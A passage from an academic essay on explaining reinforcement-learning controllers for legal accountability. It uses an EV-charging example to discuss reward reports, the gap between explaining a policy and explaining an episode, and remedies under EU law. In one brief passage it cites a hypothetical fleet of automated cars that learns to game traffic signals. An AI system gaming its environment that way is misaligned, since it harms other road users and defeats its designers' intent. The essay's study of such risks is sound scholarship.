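Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) support the third premise in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, arguing that the main risks in ordinary machine learning lie in the outputs, but that in reinforcement learning they come from how designers specify the task, including the reward. Inspecting the cuts one by one is a slow way to discover that the objective has no term for sharing the loss between homes.

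The usual objection is that a policy cannot answer "why me?", since a rule like the switching penalty treats both homes alike. Selbst and Powles have a reply, which is to combine the model with the person's own data. For a loan, that means one set of inputs. A sequential controller needs more. Write wₜ for everything that happens outside its control at step t, such as a change in the load on the transformer. If the policy leaves nothing to chance, then

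aₜ = π(sₜ) and sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ),

where f describes how the situation changes. Starting from s₀ and the outside events w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, anyone who knows π and f can reconstruct the whole trajectory. Selbst and Powles are therefore right in principle, but "the person's data" now means the starting situation and everything that has happened since. Once the operator adds those, it is explaining an episode as well as a policy.

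Selbst and Powles also assumed that current models give the same output every time, though they allowed that randomised ones might appear. Controllers that learn by trial often choose some actions at random to find out what happens. The true explanation of such an action is that the controller was experimenting, and a description of the policy shows only how often it experiments. The operator would need to record which actions were experiments.

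### Policies that keep learning

If a controller keeps learning, the policy the operator described in November may have changed by January. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback. In control feedback, a fixed policy reacts to the situation, as when the charging software responds to an overload. In behaviour feedback, new data change the policy. In exogenous feedback, the system's surroundings change in response to it, for example when households start plugging in later. A description written before use covers the fixed policy but soon becomes inaccurate if behaviour or exogenous feedback occurs.

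Here is a variant of the charging example. Each home has a button for requesting full power, and the controller tries to avoid such requests. For each home, it estimates the chance that slowing the charger will make somebody press the button. Each evening it slows the home with the lower estimate, or whichever plugged in first if the estimates are equal. It then updates the estimate for the home it slowed:

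new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × x,

where x is 1 if somebody pressed the button and 0 if nobody did. Both estimates start at 0.2. On 1 November B plugs in first, so the controller slows B, and B's owner presses the button. B's estimate rises to 0.28. From then on the controller slows A every evening. A's owner never presses the button, so A's estimate keeps falling, while B's stays at 0.28 because the controller no longer tests it. After 30 evenings, A's estimate is below 0.01. A's owner would now have to press the button on four successive evenings before the controller switched to B, although B's owner pressed it only once.

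An explanation that covered only one evening in December would omit the cause. An explanation that followed the rule for choosing a starting point would include it, because the December estimates result partly from the controller's earlier actions and can be traced back to 1 November.

A defender of the policy as the unit could answer that the policy never changed. The rule was always to slow the home with the lower estimate, and only the estimates changed. This argument always works mathematically, because anyone can count the learned numbers as part of the state and call the remaining rule fixed. It helps when there are two numbers. But if a neural network has a million changing weights, the fixed rule is just its learning algorithm, and A's owner would learn almost nothing from an explanation of it.

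### Reward reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues designed reward reports to keep up with such changes. A reward report describes what a system optimises, and the system's designers revise it for as long as the system is in use. Its six sections cover basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the technical implementation, tests, and maintenance.

For a charging controller, the section on the system's purpose would be the most revealing. Designers must list the measures in the reward, as well as those that matter for oversight but were left out, and explain both choices. A designer who had to explain why the reward ignored how the homes share the loss might well decide to add that to the reward.

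The maintenance section sets dates for reviewing the report and lists events that require an earlier review, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold. It also has a changelog that records each update and the reason for it. Gilbert and colleagues consider this the main difference from other documentation for machine learning. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) builds on the idea and argues that the language of reinforcement learning also suits systems that don't formally use reinforcement learning but keep taking in data from their environment to pursue a designer's goal.

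The changelog doesn't record changes that the controller learns by itself. In the button example, the engineers change nothing all winter, so they have nothing to enter, yet the controller changes how it treats the two homes after the first evening. A review would happen in time only if the designers had thought to monitor how often the controller limited each home.

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues also want reward reports to be usable in court as "design receipts". Showing negligence usually requires showing that a company could have foreseen the harm, which is difficult if nobody recorded what the designers expected. They imagine a fleet of automated cars that learns to game a neighbourhood's traffic signals and disrupts everyone else's journeys. Successive reports could help a court decide whether to blame designers who failed to document the behaviour, city planners who allowed the fleet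 despite a warning, or managers who hid the warning.

Using reward reports in court also gives companies a reason to write them vaguely, because a detailed warning could become evidence against them. A regulator that required the reports would therefore have to check their content. The 2022 paper's examples are a chatbot, a game-playing system, film recommendations and traffic control. They show that designers can complete the reports for varied systems, but not that a report has helped anybody win a claim.

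### Four purposes

Gyevnar and colleagues observe that laws aim both to prevent harm and to assign responsibility when it happens, and that these aims may require different kinds of transparency. The table separates two aims on each side.

| Purpose | Action | Episode | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting an outcome | Enough when one action did the harm | Best when small effects add up | Needed to object to the rule |
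| Claiming compensation | Can show a specific breach | Best for linking a breach to a loss | Can show that harm was foreseeable |
| Supervising a firm | Useful for spot checks | Tests whether controls work in practice | Best, because it covers everyone affected |
| Preventing a repeat | Rarely enough | Shows how the policy failed | Best, because it shows what to change |

To contest an outcome, people need to know what grounds they might have. *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* (Bayamlıoglu, 2021) treats the right to contest as a guarantee of due process that implies transparency. On that view, the unit to be explained depends on the complaint. An owner who says "the overload at 19:35 never happened" is disputing an action. One who says "neighbours should take turns" is disputing the policy, but may need the evening's history to discover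 that the policy affected them.

Compensation requires proof of a loss and its cause, so the claimant usually needs an account of the episode and a comparison with what should have happened. If the claimant can't get such an account, a court can help only by shifting the burden of proof. The European Commission proposed this in 2022, in a directive on AI liability that never became law. As Chung and colleagues describe the proposal, courts would have presumed a causal link in claims about high-risk systems, unless the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain the evidence and expertise to prove it.

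A supervisor must also protect people who don't know that software affected them. If it examines complaints one at a time, it could miss a policy that mostly disadvantages one district. But a firm's description of its policy may be wrong, so the supervisor should check it against recorded episodes.

Chung and colleagues note that an explanation can be accurate for one case and still give engineers too little information to control the model, which matters when the aim is to prevent a repeat. Waymo's recall over cars passing school buses is an example. Engineers would not have learned that the software prioritized clearing the road over waiting from a statement that one car misjudged one bus. They found this out by comparing events and looking for a common cause.

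### Combining the three

Since none of the units serves every purpose, the law could combine them. Operators would describe the policy before they use it, log every action, and explain an episode when somebody asks or something goes wrong. Separate laws already require much of this, but for different beneficiaries. Of the three, affected people are least likely to receive the explanation of an episode, because the AI Act's incident reports go to authorities and the Platform Work Directive has no duty to explain episodes.

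A request should trigger an explanation, but so should a measured pattern, because few people make requests, as Edwards and Veale found. If a fair coin chose which home to limit each evening, the chance of limiting A on at least 22 of 30 evenings would be about 0.8%. A threshold of 22 would therefore rarely raise a false alarm about A, and it would easily catch a controller that limited A 29 times. Such a threshold is less suitable for crashes, blackouts or forced sales, where a single event should be enough to trigger an explanation.

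The person affected should choose the outcome that needs explaining, and the starting rule described above should set the default limits of the episode. The operator could add earlier or later events if they changed how the outcome should be understood, but it could not shorten the episode. A data protection authority or court would settle disputes. This would prevent an operator from explaining only five minutes of the evening, but would still let it show that five bad evenings resulted from a fair random process.

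A person who contests an outcome or claims compensation needs an explanation based on the version of the policy in use at the time, so each log entry should include a version number. If the controller updated its policy during the episode, the explanation has to account for each action using the version that produced it. A company that wants to prevent a repeat also has to examine the current version, because its engineers may already have removed the fault or introduced another.

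Counterfactuals are harder to test when a controller learns. Suppose A's owner asks what would have happened if B's owner had never pressed the button. Rerunning a December evening with that evening's estimates would suggest that pressing it made no difference, because those estimates already reflect its effects. The operator has to go back to 1 November and rerun the learning too. This can take a lot of computation, and for a large network trained on many households it may be practical only with saved copies of the policy and the training data.

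The charging controller's records would need little storage. One row every five minutes makes 105,120 rows a year, or about 21 megabytes if each row is 200 bytes. If the policy is a network with a million weights of four bytes each, saving a copy every night for a year takes about 1.5 gigabytes. Cars would need much more space because their sensors record continuously, so a company might keep full recordings only around crashes, near misses and other triggers.

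Staff time would cost more. If an operator controlled 100,000 homes and made 36 cuts in each on 30 evenings a year, explaining every action would mean 108 million explanations a year. If instead 1% of households asked about one episode a year, and each answer took an employee two hours, the operator would need 2,000 hours, or slightly more than one full-time employee. Software could draft most of the answers, because the same few reasons would recur. A disputed trading day would take far longer to explain, since experts would have to model how other traders might have reacted.

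Of the drawbacks, the loss of privacy is the one better software is least likely to remove. In *Show Us the Data*, Grant and Wischik (2021) argue that litigants will demand both an explanation and proof that it is valid. Because machine learning finds patterns in large datasets, that demand conflicts with the privacy of the people in the data. In the charging example, proving why the controller kept choosing A means revealing that B's owner pressed the button. Operators could delete the logs after the deadline for claims. A court could also check the explanation in private, as the CJEU's ruling on CK's phone contract allows, but A's owner would then have to trust the court.
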